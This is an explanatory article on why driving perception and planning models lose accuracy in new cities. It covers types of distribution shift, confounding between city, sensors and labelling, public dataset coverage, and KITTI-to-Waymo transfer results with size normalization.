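# Why driving models lose accuracy in a new city: the sources of geographic shift in autonomous driving data

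## What changes when a driving model moves to another city

Autonomous vehicles depend on models trained on recordings of real traffic. A developer drives sensor-equipped cars through a city, people or software label the objects in the recordings, and a model learns to reproduce those labels or the human driver's path. The model usually does worse in a city that isn't in its training data. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use a *distribution shift*. The city or dataset that supplies the training data is the *source*, and the one that supplies the test data is the *target*.

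When a driving model moves to another city, the streets, cars and drivers are different, and often so are the sensors and the instructions for labelling the data. All of these differences contribute to the model's lower score, and nobody can tell from the score alone which of them caused the drop.

### What the models take in and put out

In the classical design, a vehicle runs several models in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the order as perception, prediction, planning and control.

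A perception model turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A 3D object detector, for instance, outputs a class for each object (car, pedestrian, cyclist) and a box with a position, heading, length, width and height. It uses data from lidar, cameras or both. A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, which produces a cloud of points. The pulses leave the device along a fixed number of laser lines, or *beams*, and more beams over the same vertical angle give denser points. A camera records colour and texture but not distance. A camera-based detector has to infer distance from an object's size and position in the image, which both depend on the camera's focal length and other internal properties (its *intrinsics*) and on its position and angle on the vehicle (its *extrinsics*). The *sensor rig* is the whole set of sensors, including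 their hardware models, positions and angles.

A trajectory predictor takes the output of perception as its input. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset for this task. Its inputs are the bounding boxes and velocities of nearby road users ten times a second, the state of the traffic signals, and a map with lane centres, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes the public challenge on these data, in which the predictor receives one second of history and must predict the next eight seconds of movement.

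A planner uses much the same information to choose the vehicle's own path. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a planning dataset from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A planner in nuPlan outputs a sequence of future positions and headings, which a separate controller turns into motion that a car can physically carry out.

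End-to-end models skip the separate stages and go directly from sensor data to a path or to steering and acceleration, so any difference between two cities can affect them. A planner that receives only bounding boxes and a map is shielded from some of these differences. For example, a different number of lidar beams can't directly cause it to fail in a new city.

### The factors, and the models they reach

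The things that can differ fall into three groups: how somebody measured the city, what is physically there, and how people behave.

| Group | Factor | Models it reaches most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Lidar: beams, vertical angle, range, mounting | Lidar detectors |
| Measuring | Camera: intrinsics and extrinsics | Camera detectors, above all 3D ones |
| Measuring | Annotation policy | Detectors; also predictors and planners that learn from labelled tracks |
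| Place | Size of cars and other objects | 3D detectors |
| Place | Light, weather, season | Camera models; lidar models in fog and rain |
| Place | Vegetation and buildings | Detectors, through background and hidden objects |
| Place | Road geometry and lane topology (how lanes connect, split, merge and cross) | Predictors and planners |
| Place | Signs, signals and markings | Camera models that read them, and planners that rely on the reading |
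| Conduct | Side of the road | Predictors and planners |
| Conduct | Priority rules, speed limits | Predictors and planners |
| Conduct | Habits of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | Predictors and planners |

End-to-end models belong in every row, so far as they use the sensor in question.

Differences in the measuring group are unrelated to the city itself. A different *annotation policy*, the rules for which objects to mark, how to draw boxes and which class to assign, can lower a model's score even when the street stays the same. In *MDT3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023) compared four public lidar datasets and found that the average cyclist box is 1.7 metres tall in KITTI, recorded in Germany, and 1.3 metres tall in ONCE, recorded in China. The heights differ because KITTI's boxes include both bicycle and rider, while ONCE's include only the bicycle.

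In the same comparison, the average car measures 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres in KITTI and 4.6 × 2.1 × 1.7 metres in the Waymo Open Dataset, which the robotaxi developer Waymo recorded in the United States. Labelling could again explain some of the difference, since Waymo's data have a single vehicle class that does not separate cars from trucks. But nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, has a separate truck class, and its cars are almost the same size as Waymo's, so most of the difference is probably in the cars themselves.

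Changes in light mostly affect cameras. A lidar emits its own light, and in *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation for LiDAR Perception*, Triess, Dreissig and colleagues (2021) consider the change from day to night unimportant for it. Fog and rain, however, seriously degrade its data because their droplets scatter the laser.

Road geometry affects planners most clearly. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a planner on Boston and ran it in simulated Singapore traffic, where it failed in 57.7% of scenarios. It left the road in 36.0% and collided in only 3.9%. Its inputs were nearby vehicles and road data, so neither lidar nor cameras can have directly caused the failures.

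Karnchanachari and colleagues mention several differences in driving conduct, including double parking in Boston, a local custom about who goes first at left turns in Pittsburgh, crowded casino entrances in Las Vegas and left-hand traffic in Singapore. A detector can box every car at a Pittsburgh junction correctly without modelling the custom, but a planner that doesn't model it will wait when other drivers expect it to go, or go when they expect it to wait. A change in the side of the road can cause a crash. In one of the Singapore-to-Boston runs that Wang and colleagues show, a vehicle under the Singapore-trained planner drifts to the left and hits another head-on within four seconds. *Shift & Drift* (2026), which tests nuPlan-trained planners on scenes from German cities, adds a factor related to both place and conduct: far denser crowds of pedestrians and cyclists than in the training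 data.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort shifts differently, by what happens to the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and test in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the model's input and *y* is the correct output. It separates three pure cases, which were meant for classifiers but also apply to driving.

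In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), differs between source and target, while P(*y* | *x*), the correct output for a given input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. Switching to a lidar with fewer beams also causes covariate shift, because fewer points fall on the car but the correct box around it stays the same.

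In *prior probability shift*, the frequency of the outputs, P(*y*), changes, while P(*x* | *y*), the way an object of a given class appears to the sensor, stays the same. An average scan contains 6.3 cyclists in ONCE and 0.3 in nuScenes. A detector trained in a city with many cyclists will tend to label an ambiguous cluster of points as a cyclist, and that label is more likely to be wrong in a city where cyclists are rare. For a planner, the outputs are actions, and a manoeuvre that is routine in one city may be rare in another.

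In *concept shift*, the correct output for the same input changes, so P(*y* | *x*) differs while P(*x*) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of Americans in different regions using different names for the same soft drinks. In driving, the correct side of an empty, unmarked two-way street is the right in Boston and the left in Singapore. The cyclist boxes are also a concept shift, caused entirely by labellers.

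More data from the source city do not help with concept shift, because every new example has the same old answer. Adding the missing fact to the input can help. If the map marks the direction of each lane, the Boston street and the Singapore street are no longer the same *x*, and the problem becomes covariate shift. The same difference between cities can therefore be concept shift for one planner and covariate shift for another, depending on what input each receives.

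Real moves between cities combine different kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify exporting an American car to the United Kingdom as covariate shift, because vehicle types, weather and road layout differ there. But the car must also keep left, which may change the correct output. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set combined shifts aside, arguing that they were rarer than pure ones and that nobody could yet solve them. In driving, at least, combined shifts do not seem to be rarer.

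### Scores, and the transfer gap

*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one by dividing the volume the two boxes share by the total volume they cover together. A perfect fit gives 1, and boxes that do not overlap give 0. If a detector finds a car of average Waymo size and gets the centre and heading exactly right, but draws a box of average KITTI size, the boxes share 9.4 cubic metres and together cover 16.4, for an IoU of 0.57. A common threshold for cars is 0.7, so the detection counts as a miss. Some benchmarks score in *bird's-eye view* (BEV), which shows the scene from above and ignores the height of boxes. The same pair reaches 0.65 there, which is still below the threshold. Real detectors fit their boxes partly to the points, so they would seldom keep to the KITTI size this strictly, but the example shows roughly how much a difference in size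 alone could lower IoU.

*Average precision* (AP) builds on IoU. The evaluator sorts a detector's boxes by confidence and counts a box as correct only if its IoU with a true box exceeds the threshold. As boxes with lower confidence are included, recall (the share of true objects found) rises and precision (the share of boxes that are correct) tends to fall. AP is the precision averaged over levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100, and mean AP (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. Planners are scored on other measures, such as the distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took, or the share of scenarios in which the vehicle reaches its goal. The simulated driving score in nuPlan multiplies a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort by factors for serious faults, so a scenario scores zero if the vehicle leaves the drivable area.

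*Direct transfer* means testing a source-trained model on the target with no adaptation. The *transfer gap* is the score of a model trained on the target minus the score of the directly transferred model, both measured on the target. Soum-Fontez and colleagues report that CenterPoint, a lidar detector, scored 3.0 mAP on Waymo's data when trained on KITTI and 40.2 when trained on Waymo's data. The transfer gap is 40.2 − 3.0 = 37.2 points.

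Many papers compare a transferred model's score in the new city with its score at home, but some cities are harder for every model, so the drop includes an unknown amount due to the new city's difficulty. The planner in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) scored above 97% in Las Vegas and 92% in Pittsburgh, and its developers attributed such differences to the cities. The same limitation applies to an end-to-end result in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026). A model trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes had a path error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Without a Singapore-trained model for comparison, the transfer gap cannot be separated from the difference in difficulty between the two cities.

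The transfer gap also depends on the quality of the target-trained model, so a small gap can mean either that a model transfers well or that there were too few target data to train a good model for comparison. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Boston-trained planner succeeded in 42.25% of Singapore scenarios and a Singapore-trained one in 55.49%, a gap of about 13 points. But the Singapore-trained planner was a weak baseline, trained on only 3,200 scenarios. Planners trained further in a simulator built on Singapore's map, without any examples of Singapore driving, reached 87% to 94%.

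### Confounding

Measuring an accuracy gap well is not enough to identify its cause. KITTI and Waymo's data come from different countries and different lidars. Both lidars have 64 beams, but KITTI's cover about 27 degrees of vertical angle and Waymo's about 20. Because city and lidar change together, a test between the two datasets can't show which change lowered the score, a problem called *confounding*. Triess and colleagues note that between public datasets, changes of geography and of sensor "usually occur at once", often with a change of season as well.

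Separating the effect of the city from that of the lidar requires recordings that the pair of datasets does not contain. For a model trained in city A with lidar A, testing in city B with the same lidar and annotation policy isolates the effect of the city, while testing in city A with lidar B isolates the effect of the lidar. Each test also needs its own reference model, trained on the combination being tested. Public datasets mostly offer only city A with lidar A and city B with lidar B.

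Sensor statistics can also mislead, because an effect of the place can look like an effect of the lidar. The average car in ONCE carries 424 points from a 40-beam lidar, while the average car in KITTI carries 253 from a 64-beam one, although fewer beams would normally put fewer points on a car. Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute this to ONCE's setting in dense Chinese cities with tight roads, where other cars are close to the sensor.

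*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) points out that Singapore is the only city in nuPlan with left-hand traffic. Moving a planner there from any of the American cities therefore changes the side of the road together with the road layout, the rules and the drivers. Mirroring the Boston recordings left to right would change the side of the road and keep most of the other factors the same.

### Kinds of evidence

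Researchers have worked around the missing combinations in several ways. The most basic is an inventory of where each dataset comes from, on what rig it was recorded and how it was labelled. This shows how the datasets differ, but not how much those differences reduce accuracy. Cross-dataset tests measure the loss without separating its causes. A *single-factor experiment* changes one thing, such as the lidar, the camera, the labelling rules or the light, and holds the rest of the scene fixed. It isolates a cause most clearly, but it often relies on simulation or altered recordings, and the size of the change may not match that between any two real cities.

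*Same-fleet comparisons* use cities recorded with the same sensor rig and labelled under the same policy. They remove differences in sensors and labelling but do not separate the effects of place from those of conduct. Datasets from regions with quite different road users cover a wider range of traffic, but usually with a new rig and new labels. Legal texts and sign catalogues establish the correct output for signs and rules without testing any model, while roadside observation and surveys of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians provide evidence about habits. Robotaxi developers have the most direct experience of entering new cities, but they choose what to publish about it. Attempts to divide a measured gap among its causes have to draw on all these sources.

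## Where public driving data were recorded, and with which sensors

Researchers who test whether a driving model transfers between cities mostly use public datasets, so their results depend on where a few companies and universities chose to drive and what equipment they used. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that nearly every dataset came from a single city, usually the area around a university campus or company site in Europe, the United States or Asia. Most of the recordings showed sunny urban streets in daylight. The volume of data was one reason the recordings covered such limited areas. A Ford dataset took up about 30 gigabytes per kilometre driven, so recording a whole city would have required hundreds of terabytes.

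### The main datasets

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares the cities, lidars and weather of five datasets: KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset, Argo AI's Argoverse and Lyft's Level 5. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), the engineers who built Waymo's dataset, describe its sensors and cities in detail in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* and count the cameras in three of the others. For the ONCE dataset, Soum-Fontez and colleagues give the lidar and the country but not the cameras or the weather. The newest dataset here is NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, from October 2025.

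| Dataset | Year | Where | Traffic side | Lidars | Cameras | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | Karlsruhe, Germany | Right | One, 64 beams | 4 | No | No |
| Argoverse 1 | 2019 | Miami and Pittsburgh, US | Right | Two stacked, 32 beams each | 9 | No | Yes |
| nuScenes | 2019 | Boston, US, and Singapore | Right in Boston, left in Singapore | One, 32 beams | 6 | Yes | Yes |
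| Lyft Level 5 | 2019 | Palo Alto, US | Right | One on the roof with 40 or 64 beams, two in the bumper with 40 | 7 | No | No |
| Waymo Open | 2019 | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, US | Right | One on the roof with 64 beams, four short-range | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| ONCE | 2021 | Cities in China | Right | One, 40 beams | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI | 2025 | Over 2,500 cities in the US and 24 EU countries | Right | One on the roof | 7 | Yes | Yes |

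nuPlan shares Boston and Singapore with nuScenes, and Pittsburgh with Argoverse.

KITTI's and Waymo's lidars have the same number of beams but cover different vertical angles. Soum-Fontez and colleagues list an angle wider than either, 40 degrees, for both ONCE and nuScenes. If the beams were evenly spaced, about nine would hit a car 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres in Waymo's data, seven in KITTI, three in ONCE and two in nuScenes. These figures are rough because manufacturers often space beams unevenly. Argoverse's two stacked lidars have 64 beams in total, but each beam from one runs very close to a beam from the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why their detector did worse on distant cars there.

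Even simple specifications vary with the source. Wang, Chen and colleagues list the vertical field of view of the nuScenes lidar as 27 degrees rather than 40, probably because they used only the part of each scan that falls within the front camera's image.

The datasets also cover much less of each city than their descriptions suggest. Sun and colleagues measured coverage by drawing a 75-metre-radius circle around every recorded vehicle position and taking the total area they covered. By this measure, nuScenes covers 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore together, the tracking part of Argoverse covers 1.6, and Waymo's dataset covers 76. The nuScenes results for Boston therefore come from only a few districts of the city. KITTI contains about 1.5 hours of annotated driving, nuScenes 5.5 and Waymo's dataset 6.4.

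### Geographic coverage

All seven datasets in the table come from the United States, the European Union, China or Singapore. None includes data from Africa, South America, the Middle East, Australia or India, though other public datasets cover India.

Surveys with larger samples also find that datasets are concentrated in a few countries. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu et al., 2024) reviewed 265 datasets. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) reports that, of the 191 datasets in that survey's geographic analysis, 48 came from Europe, half of them from Germany, and 40 from the United States. Germany and the United States together account for about a third of the 191. However, these counts don't reflect the size of each dataset. The survey includes both a Sydney dataset with 588 scans of objects and the Zenseact Open Dataset with 100,000 frames.

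*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reviewed 78 datasets of street scenes and could identify the countries for only 59 of them. Those 59 covered an average of 1.8 countries each, or 1.4 without the two datasets that each span 12 European countries. For 33 of the 78 datasets, the survey found no clear information about the cities. A researcher who pools datasets without this information can't tell whether a supposedly new city was already in a model's training data.

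A dataset can contain many hours of driving but cover few places. *CROWD* (2026), which introduces a worldwide collection of dashcam video, lists the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study among earlier video datasets. That study recorded about 47,000 hours, all in Northern Virginia and around Washington, D.C., and only selected events from it are public. Cityscapes covers 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, but only in daytime and without winter or bad weather.

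NVIDIA's dataset is much broader, with 1,727 hours from 25 countries. It consists of 310,895 clips of 20 seconds each, and NVIDIA gives the number of clips for every country:

| Place | Clips | Hours | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 155,360 | 863 | 50% |
| Germany | 45,673 | 254 | 15% |
| The other 23 EU countries in the dataset | 109,862 | 610 | 35% |

The number of clips per country doesn't follow population. Poland has roughly fifty times as many people as Luxembourg but only 3,340 clips to Luxembourg's 2,652. Even Bulgaria, the country with the fewest clips, has 954, or 5.3 hours, nearly as much driving as in all of nuScenes. The dataset allows comparisons between the countries it covers that weren't possible when a typical dataset came from one city.

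The only EU members missing from the list are Ireland, Malta and Cyprus, which are also the only ones where traffic keeps left. The dataset therefore seems to contain no left-hand traffic, despite spanning 25 countries, and a model trained on it would have no examples of a right turn across oncoming vehicles. Among the datasets in the table, only the Singapore part of nuScenes could provide them.

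Some other datasets include left-hand traffic. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) contains 5,053 questions about driving scenes from China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States, and traffic keeps left in four of these six countries. Japan accounts for 21.8% of the questions, and each of the other countries for between 14% and 18%. But the scenes come from six existing datasets, so the cameras and the style of recording probably change along with the country. If a model answers less accurately on Indian scenes than on American ones, the cause may be the traffic or the footage.

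### City, rig and labels change together

Any two of the five datasets that Wang, Chen and colleagues compared differ in their cities, lidar arrangement and number of object classes. Labellers used 8 classes in KITTI, 17 in Argoverse, 23 in nuScenes, 9 in Lyft's dataset and 4 in Waymo's. The number of classes is only a rough indicator of annotation policy, but labellers using 4 classes can't have been following the same instructions as those using 23. Training a model on one of these datasets and testing it on another therefore changes the location, the sensor setup and the labelling at once.

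KITTI is the only European dataset of the five and the oldest by seven years, and it contains only recordings made in clear daytime weather. A drop in accuracy between KITTI and another dataset could therefore also come from the age of the cars or from the light.

An inventory can also rule out some causes, because a factor that two datasets share can't explain a loss of accuracy between them. KITTI and Lyft's dataset both consist of clear daytime scenes with traffic on the right, so rain, darkness and the side of the road can't explain why a detector trained on one is less accurate on the other. The size of cars, the lidars, the annotation policy and the streets of Karlsruhe and Palo Alto remain possible causes.

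The inventory can't be used to rank the remaining causes, because they have no common unit. For example, 24 fewer lidar beams can't be compared directly with cars that are 0.7 metres longer. Some differences may not reduce accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a detector trained on nuScenes, which has the fewest lidar beams of the five datasets, scored higher on some of the others than on nuScenes.

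### Pairs that separate the factors

The best public comparisons for isolating the effect of the city are between cities recorded by the same fleet for a single dataset. Waymo used the same sensor suite and labelling tools in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Argoverse allows a similar comparison between Miami and Pittsburgh, and nuScenes between Boston and Singapore, although traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore.

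Differences in the amount of data can also confound comparisons between cities. Waymo's training and validation sets contain 497 scenes from San Francisco, 379 from Phoenix and 124 from Mountain View. A model trained on all the Mountain View scenes may do worse than one trained on all the San Francisco scenes simply because it has a quarter as many examples. A fair comparison needs equal numbers of scenes from each city, and preferably equal shares of night driving. About a tenth of the 1,000 scenes were recorded at night, but Sun and colleagues don't break that figure down by city.

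Some pairs of datasets were recorded in nearly the same place with different equipment. Lyft recorded in Palo Alto, only a few kilometres from Mountain View, where Waymo recorded part of its data. Training a model on one of these sets and testing it on the other would change the sensor rig and the labels while keeping the climate, cars and road design nearly constant. The test couldn't separate the effect of the rig from that of the labels. Lyft's own dataset may allow this, since its roof lidar had 40 beams in some recordings and 64 in others, apparently in the same town and under the same annotation policy.

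NVIDIA's data cover 25 countries, which could in principle provide 300 pairs of countries to compare, but the sensor rig is not quite constant. A catalogue that NVIDIA wrote for users of its software, available as a copy on mcpservers.org, describes two versions of the rig and says that roughly half of the clips do not come from the newer one. If NVIDIA used one version mainly in the United States and the other mainly in Europe, a comparison of American and German clips would again mix the effects of place and sensors. The metadata include each clip's country and rig version, so researchers can avoid this problem by using clips from only one version.

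The labels in NVIDIA's dataset are a harder problem, because software produced them and the company states that they are not ground truth. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a subset released in March 2026, has 3D boxes for about 1,100 clips, or 0.4% of the collection, but these are also software estimates. A labelling model could easily be less accurate in countries that were rare in its training data. Label quality would then vary by country, and a detector's score in Bulgaria would partly reflect the labelling software's errors. Planners and end-to-end models that learn from the car's recorded path depend less on these labels, so the dataset is better suited to comparing their performance across countries than that of detectors.

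### Describing a dataset's operating conditions

A dataset's city and lidar beam count leave out most of the road conditions that a driving model has to handle. Kroth and colleagues propose a more systematic description based on the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. They start from an existing six-layer model: the road network with its signs and signals, roadside structures, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. They then add the recording vehicle, including its sensors, and the traffic scenarios in the data.

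Much of this information is missing from published datasets, but researchers can recover some of it afterwards. For each recording, Kroth and colleagues look up the roads around the vehicle's GPS positions in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and list the road types, widths, height limits and junctions along the route. The weather service Open-Meteo can supply approximate conditions for the time and place of recording. Both sources contain errors. Volunteers may not have updated the map, and Open-Meteo calculates past weather from meteorological models, so its values may not match the conditions the vehicle drove through.

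The method found only four roundabouts in nuScenes, three in Boston and one in Singapore. A model trained on nuScenes therefore has very few roundabouts to learn from, which is not clear from the city names alone. TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a truck in Bavaria, has ten. The map showed 33 roundabouts open to trucks within 10 kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt, where Kroth and colleagues plan to record. That circle covers 314 square kilometres, while the nuScenes routes cover about 5, so the counts don't show that roundabouts are more common in Darmstadt.

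Kroth and colleagues designed the method to plan new recordings for trucks and trams, but it could also describe how a source city's roads differ from a target city's before anyone trains a model. It works less well for human behaviour, because no map or weather service can predict how other road users will move in a city where nobody has recorded yet, even though most datasets label these movements well.

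The scheme also does not cover annotation policy. Two datasets could match on all six layers, the vehicle and the scenarios, and still have cyclist boxes of different heights. Liu and colleagues call for comprehensive labelling guidelines and common data formats across datasets. These would remove one source of confounding from future recordings, but existing datasets would keep their differences unless someone relabelled them.

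## Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang and colleagues ran experiments to find which differences between datasets reduce a detector's accuracy most. They trained the same detectors on each of five datasets, tested them on all five, and concluded that differences in car size account for most of the loss. Several later papers start from this conclusion. The evidence for it is strong between KITTI and Waymo's data, but much weaker for many other pairs of datasets.

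### The transfer matrix

Wang and colleagues first made the five datasets comparable. KITTI labels only objects in view of the front camera, so they removed labels outside that view from the other four datasets, along with any object more than 70 metres away. After they thinned the largest sets, each of the four had between 11,000 and 13,200 training scans, while KITTI had 3,712. KITTI also grades cars as easy, moderate or hard partly by their height in the image, which depends on the camera, so Wang and colleagues replaced those pixel limits with distances. A moderate car in their tests is within 70 metres and at most slightly hidden.

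Their main detector, PointRCNN, works directly on the lidar points, proposing regions that might contain a car and then refining a box for each. It resamples every scan to the same number of points, which reduces differences between lidars. Their other detector, PIXOR, sorts the points into a grid and predicts boxes from above, so it has only BEV scores. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D AP for moderate cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

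| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

On Waymo's data, the KITTI-trained detector scores 12.3 and the Waymo-trained one 67.9, a transfer gap of 55.6 points. (The paper's text gives 11.9 and 85.3, which are the scores for easy cars.) KITTI's small training set could explain some of the gap, but probably not much, because the Waymo-trained detector was trained on three times as many scans and has a similar gap on KITTI (55.7 points).

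Lyft and Waymo recorded some of their data in neighbouring towns, and a detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other loses only 11.7 or 14.7 points, depending on the direction. Some gaps on nuScenes are smaller, but that is because even the detector trained on nuScenes scores only 21.2 there.

PIXOR lost more accuracy than PointRCNN when the training and test datasets differed. On Waymo's data, PIXOR's bird's-eye-view score was 76.4 after training on Waymo and 23.4 after training on KITTI, while PointRCNN's scores were 85.9 and 43.9. The Waymo-trained PIXOR scored 10.0 on KITTI. Adding PointRCNN's resampling step to PIXOR raised that to 23.8 without changing the size of any car, so differences in point density must explain some of PIXOR's loss.

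### Cars found but badly boxed

A detector can fail on a car by missing it or by drawing a box that overlaps it too little. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues took the detectors they had tested on KITTI and lowered the IoU threshold, the overlap required for a detection to count as correct. AP rose immediately, and below a threshold of about 0.4 the detectors trained on the other four datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The detectors trained elsewhere had therefore found the cars but drawn inaccurate boxes around them.

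A predicted box can be wrong in position, heading or size. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of size by giving every detection with an IoU above 0.2 the true length, width and height of the car it overlapped, while keeping the detection's heading and the centre of its base. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo's data from 12.3 to 63.0, and the Waymo-trained detector's score on KITTI from 13.2 to 60.6.

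With true sizes, the Waymo-trained detector scores 74.4 and the other detector scores 63.0. This shrinks the gap between them from 55.6 points to 11.4, which suggests that wrong sizes cause about 80% of the original gap. Comparing 63.0 with the Waymo-trained detector's score without true sizes, 67.9, gives about 90%, but that estimate is too high because true sizes also help a detector on the dataset it was trained on.

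Even that figure is approximate, because the substitution is biased in both directions. It corrects every car's size, including errors unrelated to the difference in average car size between countries, but it doesn't correct position errors caused by a wrong size. If a detector fits the near end of a car correctly but draws the box 75 centimetres too short, the centre of the box is about 38 centimetres too close to the sensor. Lengthening the box around that centre then pushes its near end past the near end of the car.

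The Waymo-trained detector's size errors on KITTI seem to come from its training data. It kept predicting boxes of roughly Waymo size, with only a slight shift towards the smaller German cars. A lidar scans a car from one side, so the detector has to infer where the far side is from the cars it was trained on, which were American.

The KITTI-trained detector loses the most accuracy close to the sensor. On Waymo's data, it scored 14.0 within 30 metres, compared with 87.2 for the Waymo-trained detector. Between 50 and 70 metres, the scores were 12.0 and 41.1. Cars close to the sensor have the most points, so a shortage of points is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

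### How a small difference in size fails the test

Wang and colleagues also collected four years of car sales data. The average car sold in Germany was 1.49 metres high, 1.79 wide and 4.40 long, and the average car sold in the United States was 1.75 high, 1.93 wide and 5.15 long. Suppose a detector draws a box of average German size entirely inside the true box of an average American car, with the heading exactly right. The IoU is then simply the ratio of the two boxes' sizes:

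- From above: (4.40 × 1.79) / (5.15 × 1.93) = 7.88 / 9.94 ≈ 0.79
- In 3D: (4.40 × 1.79 × 1.49) / (5.15 × 1.93 × 1.75) = 11.74 / 17.39 ≈ 0.67

The German box has 85% of the American car's length, 93% of its width and 85% of its height. None of these errors is large, but the ratios multiply to give an overlap of about 0.79 from above and 0.67 in 3D. At a threshold of 0.7, the detection therefore passes from above and fails in 3D. The overlap is the same wherever the smaller box sits inside the larger one, and also if an American-sized box surrounds a German car.

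The box that fails the strict threshold would count as correct at a threshold of 0.65, so the strict threshold makes size look more important than it might under another score.

### Correcting the average size

Nobody knows the true size of every car in a new city, but the average is easier to obtain. Wang and colleagues used it in a method they call *statistical normalization*:

1. Subtract the average height, width and length of cars in the source data from the averages in the target data.
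2. Add these differences to every labelled car box in the source data.
3. Stretch or shrink the lidar points inside each box to fit its new size, and put them back in the scan.
4. Train the existing detector further on the altered scans.

For the KITTI-trained detector, this raised the score on Waymo's data from 12.3 to 49.4, closing two thirds of the gap to 67.9 without any labelled Waymo scans. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes instead gave an average score of 55.3 over five rounds. The detector can also learn Waymo's point patterns and labelling habits from those scenes, so the extra six points may have come from that rather than from better sizes.

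A simpler version skips the training and adds the average difference directly to each predicted box. It raised the BEV score on Waymo's data from 43.9 to 69.1 but left the 3D score almost unchanged, at 13.1. On KITTI, it cut the Waymo-trained detector's 3D score from 13.2 to 3.7. Wang and colleagues argue that the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly to the cars it detects, so adding the full difference overcorrects.

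### Where the correction stops working

The results for KITTI and Waymo's data best support the claim that size is the main factor. The next table covers all eight cases of training on KITTI and testing on another dataset, or the reverse. The shares are calculated from the paper's scores for cars in the moderate difficulty category.

| Move | Transfer gap | Recovered by statistical normalization | Share | Gap if both detectors get true sizes |
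|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo | 55.6 | 37.1 | 67% | 11.4 |
| KITTI to Argoverse | 21.9 | 15.9 | 73% | 9.2 |
| KITTI to Lyft | 31.8 | 19.4 | 61% | 12.6 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 12.9 | 8.1 | 63% | 7.2 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 55.7 | 33.9 | 61% | 12.0 |
| Argoverse to KITTI | 37.5 | 9.1 | 24% | 21.6 |
| Lyft to KITTI | 34.6 | 23.6 | 68% | 23.2 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 58.2 | 20.3 | 35% | 25.3 |

On average, statistical normalization recovers a little over half of the gap. Across the twelve train-test pairs among the other four datasets, the mean gap is about 20 points, and the average effect of normalization is almost exactly zero. It lowered eight of the twelve scores. The one clear gain was 8.5 points from Argoverse to Waymo, the two of these four datasets that differ most in car length.

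If the correction works by adjusting size, it should fail where average sizes barely differ, as it does. Something else must therefore cause those 20 points. For example, the average cars in nuScenes and Lyft's data differ by no more than 9 centimetres in any dimension, yet moving from nuScenes to Lyft's data produces a gap of 40.5 points. Statistical normalization lowered the score by 0.5 points, while using ten labelled Lyft scenes raised it by 19. The gap is only 12.3 points when boxes are compared only from above, so most of the loss must come from boxes that have the wrong height or sit at the wrong level.

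The cross-dataset tests by Soum-Fontez and colleagues, which score several object classes together, support the same conclusion. A CenterPoint detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.9 mAP on Waymo, compared with 40.2 for one trained on Waymo, although the average cars in the two datasets differ by at most 10 centimetres in any dimension. A detector trained on ONCE, which was recorded in China, lost only 4.4 points on KITTI, while one trained on KITTI lost 50.3 on ONCE. A difference in size is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this imbalance. One reason may be that KITTI has labels only in front of the car and gave the detector no buses or trucks to learn from.

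### The size of cars and the size of boxes

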